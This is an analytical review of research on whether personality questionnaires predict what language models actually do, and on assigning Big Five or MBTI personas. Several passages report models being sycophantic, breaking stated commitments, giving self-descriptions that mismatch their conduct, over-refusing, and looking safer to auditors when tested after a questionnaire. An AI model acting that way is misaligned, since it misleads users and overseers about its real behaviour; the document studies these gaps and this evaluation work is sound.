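Card games and word-sorting tasks differ greatly from what most users ask of a chatbot. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. Each question has five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had taken a ten-item version of the BFI and rated how closely the responses matched their own thinking. A response counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

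The team then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each response and averaged these figures by trait. They used the averages to rank the five traits for each model, and compared this ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers.

The BFI-44 and the ten-item version ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77. The BFI-44 ranking agreed much less with the ranking from the model's ordinary responses, with correlations averaging .26 and ranging from −.50 to .90. Because each ranking covers only five traits, the average across eight models would usually fall between about −.35 and .35 even if the rankings were unrelated, so .26 is not clearly different from zero.

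Song, Choi and colleagues could predict which responses people would identify with from their questionnaire scores, using the relationship found in other participants' data. The mismatch in models therefore doesn't arise just because the questionnaire and the responses are unrelated.

The method has limits. A model might never write any of the five responses in practice, and a long response has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever its content. To correct for length, the team repeated the analysis with the average probability per token, and questionnaires still agreed with each other far better than with the responses.

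They also investigated why questionnaire answers look so consistent. An item such as "is talkative" makes the trait obvious, and models could usually identify which trait a BFI item measured, but they could hardly ever do this for the ordinary responses. The team then rewrote the BFI-44 items to describe concrete behaviour, so that "is talkative" became a statement about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's scores on the original items and 24% on the rewritten ones. Rewriting an item can also make it a poorer measure of the trait, so some of this fall might occur in people too. Still, the fall suggests that part of the consistency comes from models recognising what a question is about.

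### Questions about one planned behaviour

If the Big Five traits are too broad, narrower questions should predict behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, tested this with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, people mostly do what they intend. Their intentions depend on their attitude to the behaviour, how far they feel others expect it of them (the subjective norm), and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). Questions based on the theory specify the action, target, context and time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47.

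For the card game, one BFI item is about whether the model worries a lot, while one planned-behaviour item is about whether it intends to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds. The team wrote 13 planned-behaviour items for each of the same four tasks and gave them in two versions, each about a different policy, such as loss-averse or gain-seeking play. They scored the model's behaviour by how well it matched the policy in the items.

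The 11 models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the developers have since released newer models. Each model took the questionnaire and did the task under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. It did both in the same conversation in one condition and in separate conversations in another. The prompts included no instruction to act consistently with the questionnaire answers.

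The table shows average correlations with behaviour. The planned-behaviour figures use the attitude questions for honesty and the intention questions for the other tasks.

| Task | Planned behaviour, same conversation | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Planned behaviour, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .07 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | .06 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .06 | .12 |
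| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.03 | −.66 |

On the three tasks that involve a deliberate choice, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, which is within the range found in people. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at .06 to .07 on those tasks. The team ran 88 Big Five tests, two traits for each task and model, and only one was significant in the expected direction. If every true correlation had been .20, about 15 of the tests should have been significant in that direction.

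This is a poor result for the Big Five, but the comparison with people is not quite fair. The correlation of .20 in people describes differences between individuals, whereas these tests compared runs of the same model. Under identical settings, a model's Big Five scores in one conversation were almost unrelated to its scores in another, with correlations of .01 to .10. With scores this noisy, even a true correlation of .20 would shrink to between .02 and .06, which is .20 multiplied by the square root of those correlations. The experiment therefore shows that small fluctuations in one model's Big Five scores are uninformative. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model that scores high on conscientiousness behaves differently from one that scores low.

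Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the models' averages, which is closer to a comparison between people. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as expected. But models that described themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what human research predicts. Only these two of the eight results were significant. The team suggests that self-reports could still help someone choose between models, but two results from 11 models, one of them in the wrong direction, are weak evidence for this.

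Besides being specific, the planned-behaviour questions named the policy against which the team then scored the behaviour, which gave them a further advantage. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as part of what makes such questions useful. The way they scored behaviour also affects how to read the correlations, as the implicit bias task shows.

Suppose a model always sorts words in the same stereotyped way. Its behaviour matches a policy of "unbiased categorisation" badly and a policy of fast, intuitive categorisation well. If it also says, as a well-trained assistant would, that it intends to be unbiased, it reports a strong intention to follow the first policy and a weak intention to follow the second. This produces a strong negative correlation between intention and behaviour, even though the model's behaviour never changed. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative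 result to people who show more bias when they try hard to suppress it. The scoring is a simpler explanation. When the team compared the two policies using the raw bias scores, the strong negative correlation disappeared (r = .16), though the model still showed bias after saying it would be unbiased.

### What happens in a separate conversation

Users normally talk to a model without giving it a personality test, so the results from separate conversations matter most. In those conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between their planned-behaviour answers and what they did. Qwen3 235B's average correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

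Sycophancy changed the most because the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. The next table shows the models' average behaviour after different questionnaires, where deferring means changing an answer to agree with the user.

| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Dilemmas on which the model deferred | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| Planned behaviour: independent judgement, or loss-averse play | 0% | 8.1 |
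| Planned behaviour: deferring when uncertain, or gain-seeking play | 43% | 18.9 |
| BFI-44 | 17% | 13.2 |
| None | 55% | 8.9 |

The models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement, but they gave in more than half the time in a new conversation without those questions. Such questions can work much like an instruction to be independent, in which case the link between answers and behaviour disappears when the questions are removed. Even the BFI-44, which mentions neither moral dilemmas nor card games, appears to have made models less sycophantic and more willing to take risks.

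The correlation for honesty remained stronger in separate conversations, at .53, but a few models account for most of it. It was .86 or higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and .15 or lower for seven others. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a questionnaire will predict one model's behavior because it predicts another's.

### Why a persona steadies answers but not conduct

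A character description might give a model a more stable identity across conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 short descriptions, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They put the same description at the start of both the questionnaire conversation and the task conversation.

The models described themselves more consistently. The correlation between openness scores from two conversations rose from .01 to .61, and the correlation for planned-behaviour intentions rose from .53 to .67. But the link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations did not recover. It reached only .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive link gained one.

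A description of a discus thrower gives the model the same clues each time it rates how outgoing or curious it is, but it gives almost no clue about how many cards to turn over or how sure to be of a date in history.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues got a similar result with personas that named the trait directly. They told models to be agreeable, then checked whether the instruction could be detected from the models' scores. In one analysis, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied by about 50 the odds that the model had received the agreeable persona. The same increase in sycophantic behaviour raised the odds by only 3%, which was indistinguishable from no effect. A persona telling models to show self-control likewise changed their self-reports but had no reliable effect on their risk-taking.

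In Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment, persona prompts strongly influenced the tone of social media posts. But writing in an anxious or cheerful voice resembles describing a personality more than deciding whether to contradict a user does, so the result is weak evidence that persona prompts would also affect that decision.

### Competing explanations

There are several possible reasons why the scores predict so little. Human traits may be the wrong ones for language models, or they may be too broad. Training may teach models to describe themselves in ways that have little to do with how they act. Or models may have no stable dispositions for a questionnaire to measure.

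Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used traits based on what models actually do and found that self-reports on them barely tracked human ratings of behaviour either. Such traits could plausibly have worked better than human ones, because four of the Big Five nearly merge across models.

The scores fail partly because the traits are broad, since specific questions did far better than the Big Five within a conversation. But matching the question closely to the behaviour isn't always enough. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned each into a general rule for giving advice. They then built realistic dilemmas from each statement, in which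 a user had to choose between an action that fitted the rule and one that went against it. After people checked the dilemmas, 2,262 remained.

The 25 models' ratings of the rules poorly predicted their advice. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Some inconsistency is reasonable, because a sensible general rule can have exceptions, and the models had to choose one option when they might otherwise have discussed both. Still, each rule and its dilemmas came from the same statement, so a mismatch between a broad trait and a narrow task can't explain the gap.

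Training seems to affect self-descriptions more consistently than conduct. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism in their self-reports than their base models did. Song, Choi and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions on a values questionnaire. Scores on prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but responses expressing those values became more likely in only seven. The implicit bias results also fit this explanation, because the models' self-reports described an intention to be unbiased while their associations barely changed.

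Across matched settings, a model's sycophancy with a questionnaire in the conversation was unrelated to its sycophancy without one, with a correlation of −.02. The correlation was .98 for implicit bias, .45 for honesty and .41 for risk-taking. The sycophancy result doesn't show that the trait is unstable in ordinary use, because the questionnaire itself may have changed the model's behavior. A model could consistently give in to users in new conversations but do so less when the conversation includes a questionnaire. Testing whether sycophancy is stable would require comparing two sets of new conversations without questionnaires.

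The best explanation therefore probably depends on the behaviour. For implicit bias, the behaviour is stable and the self-description is misleading. For sycophancy, the surrounding text influences the model so much that a general self-description could hardly predict its behaviour. For honesty, a few models seem to give answers that match their conduct, and nobody yet knows why they differ from the others.

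### Does the MBTI do any better?

None of these experiments included the MBTI or an imitation of it. The MBTI studies described earlier compared types across models, tests and kinds of writing, but did not test whether a model's type predicts its choices in a separate task. The Big Five's failure therefore doesn't show that the MBTI would do better.

There is also little reason to expect MBTI scores to predict what a model does. The MBTI's four scales are as broad as the Big Five traits, and its items don't refer to any particular task. Reducing scores to letters would weaken any link further, lowering a correlation of .20 to about .16. The forced-choice format might help, but someone would have to test that against behaviour. A fair test would give models the official items with the answer options in both orders, run the tasks in separate conversations, and use the continuous scores as well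 as the letters.

### Safety claims based on a trait score

A high agreeableness or conscientiousness score shows how a model describes itself and is not evidence that the model is safe, honest or restrained. The best Big Five correlation in the planned-behaviour experiment was .07. At that correlation, a score above the median would raise the chance of above-median behaviour from 50% to only 52%.

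Giving the personality test first could also make a model look safer than it is. An auditor who gave these models the BFI-44 and then a sycophancy test in the same conversation would have underestimated their sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend giving the two tests in separate conversations.

The same caution applies to assistants with assigned personalities. If a company tells its assistant to be careful and then gives it a personality questionnaire, a higher conscientiousness score shows only that the assistant describes itself as instructed. The company still has to check whether the assistant makes fewer careless mistakes.

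A questionnaire could be useful in safety testing if researchers first showed that it predicted a particular behaviour in new conversations, for the model version being tested. Until then, testing the behaviour itself is safer. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) does this, measuring what models do without using self-reports or the Big Five. Behavioural tests need not be expensive. The main experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues made about 103,000 calls to models and cost roughly $200, including pilot runs. Long tasks with tools, or rare and dangerous behaviour, would cost much more to test, so a cheap questionnaire that worked would be most valuable there. But none of these studies tested whether self-reports predict that kind of behaviour.

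## Which framework works better for giving a model a personality?

The Big Five gives a developer finer control over an assigned personality, and researchers have tested that control more thoroughly. The MBTI is a quick way to create a few clearly distinct characters. None of the studies below gave the same characters to the same models under both frameworks, so the comparison is indirect.

Checking an assigned character differs from measuring a model's own tendencies. A game studio that wants a timid librarian needs to know whether the character will seem timid to players, regardless of whether the model has any personality without the prompt. The studio compares the test score with the character it requested, not with human averages, so it can use a questionnaire that would be unsuitable for ranking models against people. The score still has to reflect how the character behaves in use,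 and Han and colleagues found that a persona can change a model's self-description without changing its behavior.

### What four letters and five scales can specify

A very short prompt can assign a model an MBTI type. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) used prompts as brief as "Respond from an ISFP perspective." Models can probably act on such labels because people write about the types so often online. *Text speaks louder* (Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez, 2025) analysed a public dataset with 50 posts from each of 8,600 members of a personality forum, many of whom discuss their own type by name.

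A developer can set each Big Five trait separately and by degrees. A company training call-centre staff, for example, might want a simulated customer who is very anxious but fairly polite. The MBTI's four letters can't specify either the anxiety or the degree of politeness. Serapio-García and colleagues used nine levels per trait, which allows 9⁵, or 59,049, profiles.

Models can't portray all of the Big Five traits equally well from a prompt. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku to write texts expressing one trait at a level from 1 to 5. Human annotators rated 288 of the texts, and a classifier built on GPT-4o rated all of them. Openness came through well, but the classifier found no sign of the requested trait in nearly half of the neuroticism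 texts, and most of the models tended to sound calm even when the prompt asked for high neuroticism. Texts meant to show a middle level often came across as high or low. Molchanova and colleagues conclude that simple high and low settings are more realistic for most models. This removes much of the Big Five's advantage over the MBTI when a developer relies on prompts alone.

### Assigning MBTI types

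In *Machine Mindset* (2023), Cui, Lv and colleagues trained a separate version of a model for each of the 16 types, in English and in Chinese. For each instruction in a public collection of everyday instructions, they had ChatGPT choose the most relevant MBTI scale and write one answer for each of that scale's two letters. To make an INFP model, they trained it on the I, N, F and P answers, then on questions and answers in which it describes itself as an INFP. Finally, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers to teach it to prefer, for instance, the feeling answer to the thinking one.

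They checked the results with a slightly reworded MBTI questionnaire. They report results for each type but no overall success rate, and describe the questionnaire as only a reference point. Their caution is justified, since the second stage had trained the models to describe themselves as the target type.

Besta and colleagues used prompts alone to assign GPT-4o mini each of the 16 types, then had it answer the 60 items on the 16Personalities website five times. The scores clearly separated extraverts from introverts, thinking from feeling types, and judging from perceiving types, but sensing and intuition were harder to tell apart. However, each question came with four sample answers that fitted the assigned type, so the model could score well by copying them. Besta and colleagues argue that developers can treat the four scales as continuous. That would allow for degrees of each trait,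 but the result would be close to a Big Five model without neuroticism.

*Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* uses Jung's theory to describe a character by eight weights, with an outward and an inward weight for each of four functions (sensing, intuition, thinking and feeling). The dominant function gets more than 30% of the total, a supporting one gets between 6% and 30%, and each of the other six gets at most 6%. An INTP, for example, has inward thinking as the dominant function and outward intuition as the supporting one. The prompt gives the model this structure without naming the type.

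The team tested GPT-4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B on all 16 types, using a 93-item and a 70-item questionnaire, five times each. With the framework, every model matched the requested type in every case. When the prompt gave only the type's name, the models sometimes failed to match it on sensing–intuition or judging–perceiving. On the 70-item test, the framework raised the share of correct judging–perceiving answers by 9.75 percentage points for GPT-4 and 13.38 for Qwen3, but made almost no difference to their thinking–feeling answers.

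The perfect success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a type counted as correct if more than half of the answers on each scale matched that type. As an ESFP, Llama 4 chose the sensing option 42% of the time with the plain label and 58.5% with the framework, which was enough to pass. As an ISFP, Qwen3 chose it 96% of the time with the framework, but the two passing results counted equally.

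The framework also lets a character's type change with experience. The team wrote scenarios that each called for one function, such as a rescue from a burning building for outward sensing. GPT-4 picked the intended function more than 90% of the time in all eight sets of scenarios, while Llama 4 did so 65–80% of the time in six of them. These results show how well the models can apply Jung's categories, but not whether a user would notice a different personality. A character's type can also change abruptly. After 15 questions that called for inward thinking, GPT-4's ISTJ had become an INTP, which would be a problem for a developer who wanted a stable character.

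### Setting Big Five traits by training

Many Big Five prompts borrow phrases from questionnaires, such as "You are the life of the party". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted to base personas on how people actually write. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores, and trained five copies of Llama 3 8B to imitate people high or low on one trait each. While another model was writing a reply in a fictional conversation, they added one copy's preferences for the next token to that model's own:

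combined score = ordinary score + γ × trained copy's score

A larger γ gives the trained copy more influence. The method produced 100,000 machine-written replies in a style learned from human posts, with 20,000 for each trait, half high and half low. The team then trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on these replies, using either ordinary fine-tuning or DPO.

The next table shows the average questionnaire score across the five traits when the prompt asked for a high level and when it asked for a low level.

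| Model and questionnaire | Prompt only, high / low | Fine-tuning, high / low | DPO, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPIP-NEO-120 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, IPIP-NEO-120 | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting, but the improvement is small, and the 8B model shows none on the IPIP-NEO-120. Whether training works can also depend on the questionnaire. The 8B model trained with DPO scored 3.5 on the BFI when asked for high neuroticism and 1.1 when asked for low, but on the IPIP-NEO-120 it scored 3.8 and 3.7.

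Fine-tuning more clearly helped preserve the model's other abilities. Llama 3 70B averaged 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks without a persona. A prompt to be highly neurotic cut this to 29.1%, while the version fine-tuned for the same trait scored 59.4%. However, the highly neurotic version trained with DPO scored only 22.1%.

BIG5-CHAT sets one trait at a time, and a method that works on single traits can still fail on a whole personality. If a persona has an independent 80% chance of being on the right side of each scale, it matches all four MBTI letters about 41% of the time and all five Big Five traits about 33% of the time. Success rates for whole profiles are therefore not directly comparable between the two frameworks.

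In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-3.5, on essays by people whose Big Five traits were labelled high or low. Training made the models' questionnaire answers 15–33% less variable. But no trained model reproduced more than two of the 32 possible whole profiles, or combinations of high and low traits, and guessing would get one right on average. Gemma 7B did best, reproducing three before any training.

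The essays may contain too little information about their authors. Saeteros and colleagues trained classifiers on nearly the same collection, and they identified each trait correctly only 59–64% of the time. If errors were independent across traits, the classifiers would get all five right for about 9% of the essays.

*FATE-5*, published in October 2026, comes closest to continuous control of all five traits. The developer enters a number from 0 to 100 for each trait, and a small network turns these into 64 vectors that go in front of the model's input, where ordinary words would be. The team trained the network on roughly 30,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 from Reddit users with known Big Five scores, along with items from the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120. A second training stage made the dialogue more natural by rewarding replies that another model rated as fluent and close to the requested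 profile.

The team tested FATE-5 on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B with two questionnaires left out of the training, the TIPI and the BFI-2. Requested and measured scores correlated at .97 to .99, compared with .65 to .94 when a prompt stated the requested scores. A correlation can be high even if every score is too extreme, so the team also measured the typical error. FATE-5's was 8.9 to 12.4 points on the 100-point scale, or about 0.4 to 0.5 points on the usual scale from 1 to 5. Prompting had errors of 18.0 to 25.4 points on the 100-point scale, and always answering 50 would give an error of 28.9.

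### When the test repeats the instructions

These questionnaire results are partly circular, like those from Serapio-García and colleagues' adjective prompts. Testing the model with a different questionnaire keeps it from simply repeating an item in its instructions, but the results can still be somewhat circular.

The FATE-5 team did not have human answers for every possible profile, so they calculated the training answers from the target profile. For an extraversion target of 75, the right answer is 4 to "Is talkative" and 2 to "Tends to be quiet". A model trained this way learns to recognise which trait an item measures and in which direction, then answer at the requested level. That skill should carry over to any Big Five questionnaire, especially the BFI-2, a revision of the BFI. The near-perfect correlations are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in conversation.

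The team also ran a more independent test, in which two agents with random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic such as a stressful deadline, and judges picked the one that showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B from three AI judges and from 59 people, who made 984 ratings in all. Steering vectors, the method in the second row, directly change a model's internal activity as it writes.

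| Method | Trait correct, AI judges | Trait correct, people | Naturalness, AI judges | Naturalness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the scores | 63.7% | 73.3% | 39.4 | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 77.3% | 78.5% | 2.6 | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 78.7% | 43.0 | 67.8 |

Control looks much less precise here than on the questionnaires, though some pairs of agents had similar targets and would be hard to tell apart. According to the human raters, FATE-5 was only about five points better than an ordinary prompt. If the raters split their ratings evenly among the five methods, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so that lead could be due to chance. The AI judges rated FATE-5's dialogues the most natural of the three, but people preferred the prompted ones.

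However, training the model on Big Five questionnaires also helped in conversation. When the team left it out, the AI judges picked the right agent only 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

AI judges may be more reliable on traits than on naturalness. *PERSONA* (2026), which controls traits through a model's internal activity, compares its AI judge's trait ratings with those of three human experts and reports an average correlation of .91. This is good evidence for one judge and one set of texts, but the disagreement over FATE-5 is a reason to check AI judges against human ratings again for each new use.

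Another option is to compare a character's self-description with its choices, but the two can agree just because the same model produced both. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had four recent models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Self-descriptions on six BFI-2 facets had an average correlation of .80 with choices in everyday scenarios. The choices correlated at only .57 with ratings of the same characters by visitors to a personality website, partly because the website rates broad traits, which the team used as stand-ins for facets. Zhang and colleagues warn that a shared model style could explain part of the agreement between self-descriptions and choices.

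The best independent evidence for the MBTI comes from games. Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o agents play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Thinking types betrayed their opponent in about 90% of rounds and feeling types in about 50%. The questionnaire contains nothing like this game, so the persona affected more than how the agents described themselves. A prompt for low or high agreeableness might do the same, but the team didn't compare the two.

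They also report that thinking types changed strategy less often (.07 against .16) and interpret this as commitment to a plan. The betrayal rates alone may explain the difference. A player who chose independently each round would switch 18% of the time (2 × .9 × .1) at a 90% betrayal rate and 50% of the time at an even split. The second figure is 2.8 times the first, close to the observed ratio of 2.3.

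Ready-made types can also have unintended effects. Introverted agents did what they had announced 54% of the time and extraverted agents only 33%, although extraversion as the MBTI defines it has nothing to do with keeping promises. A developer who chose an extraverted type to make an agent sociable could also make it less honest.

### Checking a persona with a text classifier

A text classifier can check a persona without asking it any questions, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment with social media posts. Li, Liu and colleagues trained one on the Facebook posts used to build BIG5-CHAT. It identified the intended trait level in 80.4% of the texts from their trained copies of Llama, compared with 59.2% when GPT-4o mini completed the same posts from a prompt. But they had trained the copies and the classifier on the same posts. The classifier may have missed traits that a human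 reader would have recognised, because GPT-4o mini expressed them in ways that are rare on Facebook.

A classifier can also be right for the wrong reasons. Saeteros and colleagues trained classifiers on the Big Five essays and on the MBTI forum posts, then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. For the Big Five, many of the influential words made sense, such as "sorority" for extraversion and "homework" for conscientiousness. Even "hate" could count towards agreeableness, as when one student hated that her parents had to pay for her education.

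The words in the forum posts that best distinguished the types included the type names, such as "INFP" and "ENTP". The team hid these terms, which made up 1.6% of the words, and trained the classifiers again. As a control, they hid the same share of words at random. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives .50.

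| MBTI scale | Original posts | Type names hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–Introversion | .739 | .596 | .729 |
| Sensing–Intuition | .735 | .565 | .751 |
| Thinking–Feeling | .816 | .744 | .814 |
| Judging–Perceiving | .743 | .600 | .731 |

On three of the four scales, more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing came from the type names. The researchers describe this as a form of "cheating" in Dolan (2025), *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of the problem. With the names removed, the sensing–intuition classifier was still right 86% of the time, because one letter is much more common on the forum, so guessing that letter is usually correct.

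After the type names were hidden, thinking–feeling was the easiest MBTI scale to predict, with an AUC of .744, compared with .59 to .64 for the Big Five traits. This doesn't show that the MBTI scale is easier to detect in ordinary writing, because the forum members were discussing personality and their posts still contained clues, such as abbreviations for Jung's functions. The symbol that replaced the hidden words was also a clue, since it appeared more often in extraverts' posts.

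A classifier trained on such posts would be a poor check on an MBTI persona. Cui and colleagues trained their models to talk about their own types, so an "INTJ" model could pass just by mentioning its type.

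## Would traits chosen for AI systems work better?

Traits chosen for AI systems cover behaviour that matters to users but that human questionnaires leave out, such as refusing harmless requests. However, models' self-descriptions on these traits have so far been a poor guide to what they do. Ratings of what models write are more informative, though they take more work and can reflect the raters' biases.

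### Honesty, humility and dark traits

An evaluator can borrow a human framework with more relevant traits instead of inventing new ones. HEXACO, a six-factor alternative to the Big Five, adds honesty-humility, which has four facets: sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. *Your LLM, Your Style* reprints many of the items. The sincerity items are about flattery and pretending to like someone to get something from them, which is close to what evaluators call sycophancy in a model. The fairness items are about bribes, stolen goods and counterfeit money. The greed-avoidance items fit models poorly because several are about wanting expensive cars, houses and luxury goods.

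As with agreeableness, an evaluator needs the facet scores. Each facet has four items, so a model that scored 3 on every sincerity item and 5 on all the others would still average (4 × 3 + 12 × 5)/16 = 4.5.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of how personas affect bias, used the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers preferred it to a Big Five test mainly because honesty-humility is directly relevant to safety and deception. That is a good reason to want a measure of honesty, but it doesn't show that this questionnaire measures honesty in a model. Peereboom and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's honesty-humility scores rose along with its scores on dark traits, the reverse of the pattern in people.

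Tests for the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) measure relevant traits but are of little use in screening for manipulative models. EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?* collects models' answers to the Big Five, HEXACO, Dark Triad and other tests. According to Marginal Revolution's *What do the AIs think of us?* (2026), all 31 models, from seven labs, scored low on the Dark Triad. These scores don't help anyone choose between the models, and a low score could come from a model that has no manipulative tendencies or from one that has learned to deny them.

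EarthPilot also had leading models answer as a typical human would, and their neuroticism scores were 1.69 points higher on a five-point scale than when they answered as themselves. So the models' low scores for themselves don't come from a general reluctance to agree with unflattering items.

### From statements to situations

Another approach keeps the human traits but replaces general statements with situations. In 2024, Lee, Lim and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, called TRAIT, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They used a large database of common-sense knowledge to expand the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad into 8,000 multiple-choice questions about detailed scenarios, and tested nine models.

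The large number of questions makes the scores more precise. If the 8,000 questions are divided evenly among the eight traits, each trait has 1,000. A model that chose the high-trait answer half the time would then have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 11 points for a 21-item scale. But this calculation treats the questions as independent, and more than a hundred of them come from each original item. If an item suits models badly, the questions derived from it may too.

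The later paper *Measure what Matters* (2025) combines the situational format with HEXACO personas, partly because HEXACO's honesty-humility trait often predicts ethical decisions in people. But choosing an answer about a situation is still different from acting in one, and situational questions can give different results from self-ratings. Contreras cites a 2024 experiment in which the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI and 5 out of 5 on a scenario.

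### A questionnaire about what assistants do

Developers often start from the behaviour they want to prevent. Tekofsky notes in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that Anthropic's research on "persona vectors", measurable traits inside a model, examined evil, sycophancy and hallucination instead of the Big Five. Such a list suits developers' needs, but it doesn't show which traits distinguish one model from another.

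Contreras tried to find those traits from the models' own answers, starting with 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between models, including sycophancy, over-refusal, hedging and unrequested detail. For each kind, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses, for 300 items in all. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

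The statements describe behaviour rather than feelings. They avoid words such as "always" and "unnecessarily", because models tend to give uniform answers to items that contain them. To measure over-refusal, for example, Contreras asked whether a model declines requests that others might consider acceptable, not whether it refuses too much.

In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. They also took the BFI-44. Almost all of the 258,097 answers were usable, while Shao and colleagues got no usable answer to about a quarter of the items on some Big Five scales. The new wording can't fully explain the difference, because the models answered the BFI-44 almost as completely. Contreras's answer format, which required a single number in a fixed template, may have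 helped.

A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, using 100 of them. Contreras then compared the models' scores with their behaviour. Each of the 25 models responded five times to each of 20 realistic user requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, giving 2,500 responses. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on the five factors, and no judge rated a model from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the responses. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

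| Factor | A model with a high score describes itself as | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to users and engaging with them | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Staying within the request and withholding judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious and ready to refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
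| Boldness | Original, confident and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

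Noise in the human ratings explains only some of this. The highest correlation one can expect between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the reliability was .975 for the self-reports and .62 for the human ratings, so the maximum was √(.975 × .62) = .78. The observed correlation was −.14. For verbosity, the maximum was only .56 because the human ratings were much noisier, so the observed .40 was about 71% of the maximum. Verbosity is therefore the one factor on which self-reports may be fairly accurate, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

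### Why human trait words are not the only problem

Contreras kept the usual agreement scale and changed only the traits. If human vocabulary were the only reason that Big Five scores fail to predict behaviour, self-reports about refusals and disclaimers should have matched behaviour much better than an average of .09. The Big Five traits may still be the wrong ones for models, but the result shows that replacing them isn't enough to make self-reports predict behaviour.

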